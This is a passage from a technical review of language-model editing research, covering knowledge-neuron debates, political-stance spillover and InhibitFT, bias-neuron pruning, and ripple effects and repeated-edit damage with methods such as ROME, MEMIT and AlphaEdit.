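Random neurons did much worse in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, where they reduced specificity from 79.4 to 32.1 per cent. Several differences could explain this. Zhou and colleagues edited 1 per cent of GPT-2 XL's roughly 307,000 feed-forward neurons, or about 3,000, compared with FiNE's 20, and a larger random edit may do more harm. They also trained the neurons' keys, which changes when the neurons fire, and tested their edits on more questions about other subjects.

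The right way to choose neurons also depends on the editing method. *Precise Localization of Memories* applied FiNE's update to neurons selected with the integrated-gradients method of Dai and colleagues. In LLaMA-2, the new answer appeared 84.6 per cent of the time, less often than with random neurons. The gap was wider in GPT-J, where the new answer appeared 66.6 per cent of the time with neurons selected by integrated gradients, 85.6 per cent with random neurons and 99.8 per cent with the neurons FiNE itself selects.

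### Grammar and the meaning of "knowledge"

Hase and colleagues question whether tracing helps with editing. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues object instead that the patterns these methods change are not knowledge at all. They first argue that the same methods also work on grammar, which involves no facts about the world.

Niu and colleagues used the search developed by Dai and colleagues to look for neurons in BERT that distinguish "this" and "that" from "these" and "those". They found one neuron for the singular and one for the plural, in the same upper layers as the neurons for facts. Silencing the plural neuron made plural words such as "both" and "several" less likely before a noun. It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which can describe a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting", but more often comes before a plural.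 Niu and colleagues infer that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together rather than a rule of grammar.

Silencing these neurons reversed at most 5.2 per cent of the model's choices between a correct and an incorrect form. The two separate sites seen in earlier causal tracing did not appear for grammar, and many factual prompts did not show them either.

ROME changed answers much more reliably, with success rates of 96 to 100 per cent on the three relations they tested in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2. But the new answers often did not carry over to statements that should follow from them or mean the same thing:

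- After an edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with Rome, but still continued "Rome is the capital of" with Italy.
- After an edit that replaced "dentist" with "lawyer" as the person to see about a toothache, the model still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain".
- After an edit from "are" to "is" for the subject "the authors", the model wrote "the authors near the dancers is" but kept the correct verb for "the pilots".

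These examples are good evidence that ROME changes a link between particular words, but weaker evidence about how the model stored the original fact. An edit that doesn't carry over to "tooth pain" shows the edit's limits, and the model may have learned the link to dentists from many separate sentences. The reverse test also needs a comparison with ordinary fine-tuning, because training on "The capital of Canada is Rome" may not teach the reverse either.

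Part of the disagreement is about the word "knowledge". Niu and colleagues expect knowledge to hold when a synonym is swapped in or the sentence is reversed. An association, as the term is used here, can be much narrower. FiNE's edits generalize better than ROME's to other names for a subject, but this doesn't show whether they also work for reversed sentences.

Niu and colleagues accept the finding about tracing but reject the conclusion that understanding a model's mechanisms may not help to change its behaviour. They think editors have looked at too small a part of the mechanism, and that better edits will have to account for attention and the whole path from prompt to answer.

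### Whether the best site depends on what the model learns

If tracing doesn't identify the best place for an edit, researchers can try several places and compare the results. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (Ramnauth and Scassellati, 2026) does this for five kinds of learning, including new words, new facts and rules of behaviour. The researchers used LoRA, which freezes a model's weights and trains small additions to them, and placed the additions in an early, middle or late quarter of the layers, or in all of them. This method is much coarser than editing neurons, and it adds new material to the model instead of overwriting a particular old answer.

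For each kind of learning, they created 25 items and measured acquisition (success on direct questions and paraphrases), transfer (success on new uses of the item) and boundedness (whether the model holds back where the item does not apply). The results for facts in Llama 3.1 8B were:

| Layers trained | Acquisition | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 32.4% | 20.4% |
| Late | 52.1% | 63.1% |
| All | 89.6% | 82.0% |

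Training only the late layers taught facts better than training any other single region, but training all layers taught them far better. Boundedness, however, was 23.8 percentage points higher with late-layer training than with all-layer training.

New words followed a different pattern. Training only the early layers gave 97.2 per cent acquisition, almost as high as training all layers, and raised boundedness from 39.7 to 68.0 per cent, but the model was much worse at transferring the words. For rules of behaviour, training late layers worked better for learning the action, and training middle layers for learning when to withhold it. Training all layers involves four times as many additions as training a quarter of them, but the main patterns largely held when Ramnauth and Scassellati equalised the number of trained weights.

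Late layers transferred facts better than early layers in all five models tested. ROME and FiNE act at different points in the prompt, which may explain why ROME edits the middle layers instead. ROME changes the output at the subject's last token, and later attention layers still have to carry the result forward. FiNE scores neurons at the end of the prompt, where late layers can act directly on the answer, and most of the neurons it selects are in the higher layers. The best layer to edit therefore probably depends on both the editing method and what the model is learning.

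The model also matters. Across the five models, the choice of model accounted for 34.2 per cent of the variation in the patterns, and the kind of learning for 25.0 per cent. Ramnauth and Scassellati set the amount of training using Llama alone, which may have exaggerated the differences between models. But Wan and colleagues also found that the best layer for their added neuron differed between models: layer 9 in GPT-J, layer 14 in Llama-3 and layer 29 in Phi-2.

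## Stance and bias experiments: changing one topic without shifting the others

A fact edit has one intended outcome, such as naming Los Angeles instead of Tokyo. An attitude is harder to edit because it shows in many answers, and changing it on one topic tends to change it on others. *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* (2024) introduced IDEOINST, a set of about 6,000 political questions, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 or Llama-2-7B on 100 question-answer pairs about one topic was enough to shift the model's answers on unrelated topics too. GPT-3.5, the more capable of the two, was easier to shift.

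Changing a model's stance on crime may therefore also change what it writes about the economy. In *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the neurons responsible for this spread and tried to limit it by freezing them.

### Comparing left-trained and right-trained copies

IDEOINST covers crime, race, the economy, immigration, gender and science. For each topic, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of a model on the left-leaning answers and another on the right-leaning ones. They then ran both copies on the same prompts and responses and recorded the activation of every feed-forward neuron at each token of the response. A neuron's score is

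score = √(average of (activation in right-trained copy − activation in left-trained copy)²)

where the average runs over all response tokens. Squaring discards the direction of the difference. A neuron whose activation is always 1 higher in the right-trained copy scores 1, and so does a neuron that is 1 higher on half the tokens and 1 lower on the other half.

For each of the six topics, they kept the top 5 per cent of neurons. About 4.35 per cent of all neurons (about 20,000 in Llama-3.1-8B) appear in all six lists, and they call these general political neurons. The rest of each list, about 0.65 per cent of all neurons, are its topic-specific neurons.

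About 87 per cent of each list is common to all six topics, far more than chance would produce. The lists clearly have a common cause, but it may not be politics. As with mean difference, neurons with generally large activations are more likely to rank high, so the same ones could do so in a comparison of any two fine-tuned copies. Repeating the procedure with formal and informal answers, for example, would test whether the same neurons ranked highest. The label "topic-specific" is also imprecise, because a neuron that appears in five of the six lists counts as specific to each of the five.

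To test whether the neurons affect the model's stance, Zhang and colleagues used activation patching. While the original model wrote its answers, they replaced only the chosen neurons' activations with those from a copy trained to lean right. The original models mostly leaned left. Patching the general neurons moved the answers to the right on every topic, while patching the topic-specific neurons mainly moved answers on the topic they came from. This held in four Llama and Qwen models.

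The patch is a stronger test than the ranking, but it copies the activations of thousands of neurons from a model trained to lean right. Copying that many may transfer much of what the training changed, whichever neurons the researchers choose. Zhang and colleagues do not report a comparison in which they patch the same number of random neurons.

### InhibitFT and the remaining spread

The InhibitFT method fine-tunes a model on right-leaning answers about one topic while freezing the general neurons. At each training step, it sets the gradients of those neurons' output weights and biases to zero, leaving the other weights trainable.

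The experiment freezes the general neurons rather than ablating them, so it doesn't show how the model would behave without them. Their activations can still change, because training alters the layers that feed into them.

A second model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled each answer as left-leaning (−1) or right-leaning (+1). The tested model's average label on a topic is its stance. The spillover error is the root mean square of the change in stance on the five topics left out of the fine-tuning. If stance on all five shifted equally to the right, an error of 0.85 would mean a net switch from left to right in about 42 per cent of answers. The table gives the errors for Llama-3.1-8B.

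| Fine-tuned topic | Ordinary fine-tuning | InhibitFT | Random neurons frozen | Fall with InhibitFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 0.847 | 0.433 | 0.907 | 0.414 (49%) |
| Race | 0.517 | 0.278 | 0.717 | 0.239 (46%) |
| Economy | 0.682 | 0.439 | 0.717 | 0.243 (36%) |
| Immigration | 0.679 | 0.479 | 0.691 | 0.200 (29%) |
| Gender | 0.499 | 0.396 | 0.514 | 0.103 (21%) |
| Science | 0.547 | 0.505 | 0.577 | 0.042 (8%) |
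| Average | 0.629 | 0.422 | 0.687 | 0.207 (33%) |

Zhang and colleagues report an average reduction of 20.6 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B and about 20 per cent overall. The 20.6 per cent figure matches the average absolute fall of 0.207, which is about 33 per cent of the starting error. The two Qwen models similarly had absolute falls of about 0.20 and relative falls of 35 and 38 per cent. For Llama-3.2-3B, they report 20.3 per cent, but their table gives an average fall of 0.152, or 40 per cent of the starting error. The method therefore works better than the headline figure suggests, though about two thirds of the spillover remained in Llama-3.1-8B.

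Freezing random neurons did not help in this model, so the choice of neurons mattered. But for race, random freezing raised the error by 0.200, almost as much as InhibitFT lowered it on average. Such a large effect suggests that results may vary a lot between training runs, and the paper reports no repeated runs. Each stance score is also based on 100 questions, which gives a sampling error of about 0.1 when the score is near zero, so the small improvement for science could easily be due to chance.

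Freezing more neurons increased the spillover further. When Zhang and colleagues widened each list from the top 5 to the top 25 per cent, the error after training on crime rose from 0.433 to 0.703, even though the larger frozen set contains the smaller one. They suggest that the wider lists separate general and topic-specific neurons less precisely. Freezing crime-specific neurons might shift the training to other weights that affect more topics. A stance can evidently spread even when the output weights of the general neurons don't change.

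### What the stance and utility scores measure

The evaluator, GPT-4o-mini, had to choose between left and right, with no neutral option. The prompts told the tested model to reflect "a leaning perspective" and to make sure the evaluator could infer it. The experiment therefore measures which side a model takes when told to take one. It can't show whether training made the model less balanced when answering ordinary questions.

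A left-or-right label also misses movement within one side. Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025), in *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models*, fine-tuned three models on positions from Progressive-Left to Conservative-Right. Fine-tuning made the models much better at expressing these differences, while explicit prompts helped only a little. Training on another topic could therefore move a model from a moderate to a radical position without changing its left–right score.

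The topics overlap. IDEOINST's crime questions include one on whether the criminal justice system treats black people less fairly than white people. Some of the apparent spread from crime to race may therefore come from training on questions about race.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that InhibitFT doesn't reduce the model's usefulness, but they measured only the grammar of its political answers (CoLA) and how closely those answers relate to the question (MNLI). Neither score would detect a loss of factual knowledge or arithmetic ability. The grammar scores for Llama-3.1-8B all lie between 0.032 and 0.073, which makes the methods hard to distinguish. The tables also compare the fine-tuned models only with one another, so they don't show how much fine-tuning degraded the original model.

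### Fairness Pruning

Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López (2026), in *Fairness Pruning*, removed neurons outright. They wrote pairs of prompts that differ in one attribute, such as a Christian or a Muslim applying for a job. For each pair, they averaged a neuron's activation over each prompt and took the absolute difference:

BiasScore = average over pairs of |average activation on prompt 1 − average activation on prompt 2|

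They then zeroed all the weights into and out of the highest-scoring neurons, without retraining. They removed at most 40 of the 131,072 feed-forward neurons in Llama-3.2-1B, or 0.031 per cent.

They measured the result with BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about pairs of people. The text settles the answer in the clear questions but not in the ambiguous ones, where the right choice is "unknown". A positive bias score means the model's choices lean towards the stereotype, and a negative score means they lean against it. The table shows the scores for religion after neurons selected for religion were removed.

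| Model | Neurons removed | Bias, ambiguous questions | Bias, clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0 | 5.33% | 3.74% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 | 5.00% | 4.76% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 5 | 3.67% | 4.63% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 40 | 6.67% | 6.62% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0 | 6.00% | 3.84% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5 | 6.67% | 4.00% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 20 | 1.50% | −1.67% |

In the smaller model, removing five neurons reduced the bias on ambiguous questions, but removing 40 raised the bias scores for both ambiguous and clear questions above their starting points. In the larger model, removing five neurons raised both scores slightly, while removing 20 changed the score for clear questions from positive to negative.

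Removing the same neurons could also improve the output for one prompt and worsen it for another. After Martra and colleagues removed five neurons selected for race and ethnicity from Llama-3.2-1B, its continuation about a police officer approaching a Black man changed from a threat to shoot him to a plan to search him. But in its continuation about a Latino family, the neighbours now "started to hate them", which the original model had not written. Martra and colleagues chose these examples to show the range of outcomes, so the examples don't show how common each outcome is.

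Llama-3.2-1B kept an average of 99.49 per cent of its general ability across five tests in each of four runs, which removed either 5 or 20 neurons. The abstract links this figure to removals of up to 40 neurons, but general ability was not tested in the 40-neuron run or in the 20-neuron run that reversed the sign of the bias in the larger model. The largest changes in religious bias therefore came from runs whose effect on general ability is unknown.

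Percentages of the original score can also make a loss look small. Llama-3.2-1B starts at 32.0 per cent on MMLU, where guessing gives 25 per cent, so a model reduced to guessing would still keep 78 per cent of its score. The actual changes were much smaller, which supports the claim that removing a few of these neurons does little general damage. They don't show that Martra and colleagues are right to conclude that bias and ability use separate circuits. In *Fairness Evaluation and Inference Level Mitigation in LLMs* (2025), permanently zeroing bias neurons gave the largest immediate reduction in bias but made answers shorter, vaguer and off-topic, even for neutral prompts.

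The effects also spread from one kind of bias to another. In Salamandra-2B, a model with a large share of Spanish in its training, removing five neurons selected for age moved the religion score on ambiguous Spanish questions from −9.72 to −14.81 per cent. Martra and colleagues measured the overlap between two categories' lists of neurons by dividing the number on both lists by the number on either. In the Llama models, the overlap ranged from 0.204 to 0.324. For two lists of equal length, an overlap of 0.204 means they share 34 per cent of their neurons, and 0.324 means they share 49 per cent. The categories are therefore less separate than the paper suggests when it infers that at least two thirds of each category's neurons are unique to it.

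### Why the size of a response gives no direction

BiasScore measures how much a neuron's activation differs between two prompts. Whether removing the neuron lowers or raises a bias also depends on what its activation does to the answer. Ignoring any reaction from later layers, a neuron's part in the bias is

contribution = (activation on prompt 2 − activation on prompt 1) × effect of one unit of activation on the stereotyped answer

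Removing the neuron removes this contribution, so the bias falls if the contribution was positive and rises if it was negative. BiasScore uses only the size of the first factor and leaves out the second.

In the following invented example, the bias is how much higher a hostile continuation scores when the prompt mentions a Muslim instead of a Christian.

| Neuron | Activation, "Christian" | Activation, "Muslim" | BiasScore | Effect of one unit on the hostile continuation | Contribution to the bias |
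|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 2 | −0.5 | −1 |
| B | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 | −2 | +3 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The total bias is 1.5. Neuron A has the highest score, but it was suppressing the hostile continuation, so removing it raises the bias to 2.5. Removing B as well lowers the bias to −0.5, reversing its sign. The bias followed the same sequence in Llama-3.2-3B, where removing five neurons raised it slightly and removing 20 reversed it on the clear questions.

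Martra and colleagues plan to use prompts whose biased side is known in advance, which would give each activation difference a sign. A useful score also has to include how the activity affects the answer. B's activity suppresses hostile text, and B is less active on the "Muslim" prompt, so it adds to the bias. The signed difference alone would suggest that B works against the bias, because it would reflect only the lower activity.

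The score for political neurons also doesn't show which way a neuron shifts the model's stance. This matters less here because InhibitFT only freezes the neurons, whatever their direction. If someone deleted the general political neurons instead, they couldn't use the scores to predict which way the model's stance would shift.

### Scores that include the direction

Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2026), in *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, used a signed version of integrated gradients. They gave the model a sentence with a missing word, such as "___ are always too sensitive about things", and applied the method to the gap

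P(stereotyped answer) − P(other answer)

rather than to a single answer's probability. A neuron that widens the gap receives a positive score, and they silenced the neurons with the highest scores. For comparison, they also selected neurons by how often they were active on stereotyped sentences and on ordinary Wikipedia text, which does not show how the neurons affect an answer.

The table shows bias on ambiguous BBQ questions in four languages and accuracy on multilingual knowledge tests. A bias score of zero means the model leans neither towards nor against the stereotype.

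| Model | Bias, original | Bias, neurons chosen by frequency silenced | Bias, neurons chosen by signed score silenced | Knowledge, original | Knowledge, signed-score neurons silenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.07 | 53.5% | 43.2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 41.0% | 39.5% |

The signed score did better in all three models, as expected if direction matters. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the frequency score, because Wikipedia text also differs from the stereotyped sentences in style, and some of the neurons the frequency score selected may respond to that difference.

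Llama's bias score fell almost to zero, but some of that fall may come from general damage, since the model also lost about a fifth of its knowledge score. A model that answered at random would score zero on bias, because half of its guesses about people would fit the stereotype and half would not.

*Tracing Stereotypes in Pre-trained Transformers* (2026) also selected neurons linked to particular stereotyped answers. Suppressing them reduced stereotyped behaviour with little effect on software-engineering tasks. Martra and colleagues had mixed results, and they attribute the contrast to the difference in how the two studies selected neurons.

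Direction doesn't solve the problem of shared neurons. Gamboa and colleagues listed 500 neurons for each of seven kinds of bias, including gender, age and disability, and compared the lists. Two lists shared from 11.4 to 80.8 per cent of their neurons, depending on the model and the pair of biases. Silencing the neurons for one bias would therefore often silence many neurons linked to another.

### Gender neurons and general neurons

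Yu and Ananiadou (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in LLMs via Interpretable Neuron Editing*, examined how Llama-7B comes to favour "woman" after "The nurse is a" and "man" after "The guard is a". They also count coordinates inside attention heads as neurons. One of these, in layer 18, promotes words such as "himself" when its activation is positive and words such as "herself" when it is negative. Its activation was 0.38 for the guard prompt and −0.41 for the nurse prompt. The same neuron supported both stereotypes, so silencing it would weaken both.

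Other neurons ranked high for gender bias but also affected the model's general abilities. They are in the first layers and respond to the special token that marks the start of every text. Setting two of them to zero cut the model's accuracy in reading comprehension from 63.5 to 31.5 per cent and in arithmetic from 51.9 to 7.5 per cent. For example, the model then completed "3+5=" with 1 instead of 8. The damage spread because later neurons received different inputs, and some that had pushed the model towards the right answer now pushed it away.

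Averaging over more examples didn't filter these neurons out. Across 1,000 sentences about jobs, traits, hobbies and other everyday words, both still ranked in the top ten. Yu and Ananiadou therefore added two filters to their selection:

- They collected 150 candidates, made up of feed-forward and attention neurons that directly promote the gendered word and earlier feed-forward neurons that activate them.
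- They excluded neurons that act mainly at the start token.
- They silenced each remaining candidate separately, measured the effect on gender bias and arithmetic, and chose 50 to edit.

They compared this method with silencing the 50 neurons with the largest activations, regardless of sign, and with fine-tuning on 1,000 sentences that reversed the stereotypes, such as "The nurse is a man". The StereoSet score in the table is higher when a model prefers sensible sentences and shows no preference between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped ones. The WinoGender gap is the difference in how predictable the model finds paired sentences that differ in gender.

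| Model and method | StereoSet (higher is better) | WinoGender gap (lower is better) | Reading | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B, original | 58.5 | 0.95 | 63.5% | 51.9% |
| Llama-7B, largest activations | 62.8 | 1.16 | 31.5% | 7.2% |
| Llama-7B, filtered neurons | 61.6 | 0.81 | 63.5% | 52.0% |
| Llama-7B, fine-tuning | 65.3 | 0.63 | 55.5% | 54.2% |
| Vicuna-7B, original | 60.1 | 1.16 | 66.0% | 2.4% |
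| Vicuna-7B, largest activations | 58.6 | 0.13 | 29.5% | 0.0% |
| Vicuna-7B, filtered neurons | 61.0 | 1.05 | 66.5% | 2.8% |
| Vicuna-7B, fine-tuning | 65.3 | 0.88 | 64.5% | 2.3% |

Editing neurons chosen by the size of their activations widened the WinoGender gap in Llama and nearly eliminated it in Vicuna, a closely related model. But the edited Vicuna had also lost most of its ability to read and answer questions, so its small gap does not count as a success.

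The filtered edit avoided this damage but changed the bias only modestly. Fine-tuning, which taught the opposite association directly, reduced the bias more on both measures. However, it lowered reading accuracy by 8 percentage points in Llama and 1.5 points in Vicuna, with larger losses on a science test. Yu and Ananiadou did not try fine-tuning the model with the general neurons frozen, which might have kept more of the benefit with smaller losses in accuracy.

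### Stereotypes and the meaning of gendered words

Reading and arithmetic tests would not detect damage to knowledge closely related to the bias. For example, an edit that stops a model from associating "nurse" with women should not remove its association between "sister" and women. In *GKnow*, Veloso and Schütze (2026) tested both kinds of association in Llama-3.1-8B. They used integrated gradients to find the neurons that contribute most to stereotyped gender predictions, set those neurons' activations to zero, and measured how the model divided probability among three answers: the expected gender, the opposite gender and a neutral word.

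| Neurons silenced | Stereotyped prompts: expected gender | Stereotyped prompts: neutral word | Factual prompts: correct gender | Factual prompts: opposite gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.7% | 3.4% | 91.5% | 7.2% |
| 10 | 63.6% | 10.0% | 90.1% | 7.9% |
| 50 | 47.0% | 29.2% | 79.9% | 12.4% |

Silencing 50 neurons weakened the stereotypes by 20.6 points, mostly in favour of neutral words. It also weakened the correct associations for words that are gendered by definition, by 11.6 points, so the two kinds of association don't depend equally on these neurons. A benchmark with only stereotyped prompts would have missed this factual loss and counted the whole change as an improvement.

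## Side-effect studies: what rewriting does to the rest of the model

An edit that changes the target fact can still cause problems elsewhere in the model. The model may not update facts that follow from the new answer, which researchers test with questions that combine the edited fact with others. It may start giving wrong answers to unrelated questions it used to answer correctly. It may also lose general ability, which researchers measure with exams such as MMLU or with perplexity on ordinary text. Passing one of these tests does not mean the model will pass the others.

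### Implied facts and the new sibling of Prince

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) uses "ripple effect" for everything else that should change when one fact does. Its benchmark, RippleEdits, has six types of test. One example edit gives the musician Prince an invented sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

| Type of test | Question after the edit | Right answer |
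|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Who is a sibling of Nicholas Carminowe? | Prince |
| Compositionality I | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | Carminowe's profession |
| Compositionality II | Who is a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Nicholas Carminowe |
| Subject aliasing | Who is a sibling of Prince Roger Nelson? | Nicholas Carminowe |
| Preservation | Who is a sibling of Prince, other than Carminowe? | Tyka Nelson |
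| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | Same as before |

The last two types check facts that should stay as they were. The right answers involve some choice, because an invented fact doesn't determine which of the conflicting older facts should change. For example, Cohen and colleagues elsewhere describe a rule that siblings have the same mother, and under that rule Prince would acquire Carminowe's mother.

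They counted only successful edits, and only questions that the model could answer beforehand. The table gives GPT-2 XL's accuracy on four types of test. MEND trains a separate network to convert ordinary gradients into narrower edits.

| Method | Logical generalisation | Compositionality I | Compositionality II | Relation specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | 39.1% | 17.0% | 13.6% | 34.4% |
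| ROME | 26.5% | 37.9% | 37.7% | 37.6% |
| MEMIT | 29.0% | 35.3% | 39.1% | 39.1% |

Subject aliasing was much easier, with scores of at least 86.8 per cent for every combination of model and method. This fits how ROME works, since another name for Prince probably produces a similar key and so receives most of the change, while a question that starts from Carminowe produces a different key and receives little of it.

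When an edited model got an implied fact wrong, it usually didn't give its original answer. In a sample of 200 failures after ROME edits to LLaMA, the model gave the original answer in 20.5 per cent. In 45 per cent it wrote something like "unknown", and in the rest it gave a wrong answer or unrelated text. Edits to well-known subjects generalised less well, probably because more facts depend on those subjects. In GPT-J, ROME scored 53.8 per cent on logical generalisation for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5 per cent for popular ones.

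Putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", worked better than any change to the weights. It beat ROME by 29 points on average in LLaMA. The model could evidently draw many of these conclusions when the fact was in the prompt.

### The same edits in a chat

Standard tests of implied facts give the model an unfinished sentence, such as "The name of the position held by the father of Thomas Davis Lamb is", and check the next words, so the model cannot name the father first. In *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead asked edited chat models such questions as a user would and let them answer freely. Another language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, scored how well the answers matched the new fact.

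The table lists two measures of unwanted spread beside these scores. The first is how often the model ranks the new answer above the correct one on questions about a different property of the same subject. The second is how often it does so on questions about the same property of a different subject.

| Model and method | Implied questions in chat (out of 100) | New answer spreads to the same subject | New answer spreads to other subjects |
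|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 3.4 | 2.2% | 10.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuning | 17.8 | 88.2% | 92.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ROME | 55.0 | 57.4% | 15.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MEMIT | 52.0 | 72.9% | 18.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, original | 6.4 | 6.3% | 13.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, fine-tuning | 49.6 | 91.7% | 93.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ROME | 65.8 | 67.3% | 18.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, MEMIT | 60.8 | 75.3% | 18.6% |

ROME, a 2022 method, does far better here than its reputation suggests. After ROME edits to Qwen3.5-9B, 56.7 per cent of answers got the top mark and 24.2 per cent got zero. Among the correct answers, 81.3 per cent stated the intermediate fact first. Writing that fact down puts the model in much the same position as having it in the prompt, which may be why chat helps so much.

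Ye and colleagues also explain why the older test is so hard to pass. An edit specifies the answer to only one prompt, and many different sets of weights produce that answer but give different answers to other prompts. For example, the two toy edits in the section on fact editing agreed on the Eiffel Tower but disagreed on the Louvre. The weights a method finds depend on its design and on settings that have little to do with the fact.

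The chat results don't cover facts that should stay the same. The table's measures of spread still use the older format, so they don't show whether an edited Qwen would also get the subject's other properties wrong in a chat.

### Unrelated facts that change

The last two columns of the table show that ROME and MEMIT hardly disturb other subjects, but often turn an edit to one property of a subject into a rule that gives the new answer whenever that subject appears. This happens partly because the key comes from the subject, and partly because of a setting. ROME and its successors search for the new output vector with a very high learning rate, 0.5, and then shrink the result if it has grown too long. Ye and colleagues found that these vectors lie far outside the model's normal range. Lowering the rate to 0.01 fixed this, and MEMIT then overfitted less than MEMIT-LTI, a version with three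 sets of added constraints to prevent overfitting.

Other changes are harder to predict. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) attributes them mainly to correlations between facts in the model's internal space. These correlations may not match the connections a person would make, so an edit can affect what the model says about a fact that nobody thought to check.

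Fine-tuning disturbs other subjects as well, as the invented biographies in the first section showed. Zucchet and colleagues connect this loss of old facts with hallucination. As soon as their model had learned facts about individuals, it also became overconfident about people it had never seen. A confident wrong answer produces a large training step, and the step alters feed-forward weights that old facts use too. In the toy model,

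change in an old score = learning rate × error on the new fact × (new key · old key)

Suppose "The Colosseum is in" has the key (1, 1, 1). The original model gives Paris a probability of 0.88. One training step towards Rome lowers every weight by 0.88, and because the dot product of this key with the Louvre's is 3, the Louvre's score falls by 2.64. The second row of the table shows the effect of also training on the Louvre at each step, a remedy known as replay.

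| Training | Louvre: P(Paris) at the start | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colosseum only | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.34 |
| Colosseum, with the Louvre replayed | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.78 |

Replay hardly helps at first, because while the model still answers the old questions correctly, the training loss on them is low and barely changes the weights. Replay starts to correct the model only after those answers get worse. This could explain why mixing in old biographies reduced how much the model had forgotten by the end but not the initial drop. The replayed text must also exclude any association being replaced, or training will restore it.

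### Damage from repeated edits

Many early studies edited one fact, tested the model and then restored the original weights before the next edit. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024) showed that even one edit could make a model collapse. It counted a model as collapsed when its perplexity exceeded 1,000, meaning that its prediction of the next word was about as uncertain as a choice among 1,000 equally likely words. Single ROME edits from CounterFact collapsed each of the three models tested, and in the worst cases performance on ordinary tasks was severely damaged. Collapse was frequent with KN, an older method that edits knowledge neurons.

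If the weights are never reset between edits, each edit also disturbs the ones before it. Suppose every edit shifts an unrelated answer by 1 per cent of the amount needed to change it. A hundred shifts in the same direction would change the answer, while a hundred in random directions would typically add up to 10 per cent of that amount. Real edits are probably somewhere in between.

In *AlphaEdit*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) made 2,000 edits to LLaMA-3 8B in batches of 100, then tested them all. Efficacy here is the share of edits for which the new answer is more likely than the old one, so choosing at random would score 50 per cent. Specificity again measures locality.

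| Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7.9% | 10.6% | 89.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 83.3% | 67.8% | 46.6% |
| ROME | 64.4% | 61.4% | 49.4% |
| MEMIT | 65.7% | 64.7% | 51.6% |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 94.2% | 67.9% |

ROME and MEMIT, which succeed almost every time with single edits, ended up not far above chance.

### How AlphaEdit protects old facts

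AlphaEdit changes the same matrix W as ROME, the second matrix of a feed-forward block, but only in directions that old facts hardly use. It needs three sets of keys:

- K₀ holds the keys of facts to protect, taken from 100,000 Wikipedia facts.
- K₁ holds the keys of the new facts, and V₁ the outputs they should produce.
- Kₚ holds the keys of facts edited earlier.

The method first computes K₀K₀ᵀ and finds its eigenvectors. These are directions in the space of neuron activations, each with an eigenvalue that measures how strongly the protected keys use it. It keeps only the directions with eigenvalues of at most 0.01 and puts them in a matrix U. The projection P = UUᵀ then strips everything else from a proposed change Δ. If P removes the protected keys completely, so that PK₀ = 0,

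(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

and the protected facts produce exactly the same output as before. Within these limits, AlphaEdit looks for the Δ that minimises

‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔPKₚ‖²

The first term rewards the new facts, the second keeps the change small, and the third discourages damage to earlier edits. With R = V₁ − WK₁ for the gap between the desired and the current outputs, the change has a closed form:

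ΔP = RK₁ᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. MEMIT's formula has no P, and K₀K₀ᵀ takes the place of I, so MEMIT weighs damage to old facts against success on new ones instead of ruling it out.

For a single edit with key k and no earlier edits, the formula closes a fraction q/(1 + q) of the gap, where q = kᵀPk is the squared length of the part of k that lies in the free directions. In the toy model, with the Louvre protected, the Eiffel Tower has q = 2.8. The edit raises P(Rome) from 0.02 to 0.87, and the Louvre stays at 0.95. But the model still completes the paraphrase "Visitors will find the Eiffel Tower in" with Paris, with probability 0.67. Protecting three facts with independent keys would use up all three dimensions, so q would be zero and the model could not learn anything new.

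A real block has thousands of neurons, but far fewer than 100,000, so the protected keys may leave no direction completely unused. AlphaEdit therefore needs the cut-off of 0.01, which makes the guarantee approximate. The guarantee also covers only facts whose keys the sample represents well. Specificity in LLaMA-3 fell by 21.6 points after 2,000 edits, although it fell less than with the other methods. On six general language tasks, Fang and colleagues report that the model kept its original performance through 3,000 edits, while the scores of rival methods were approaching zero after 2,000.

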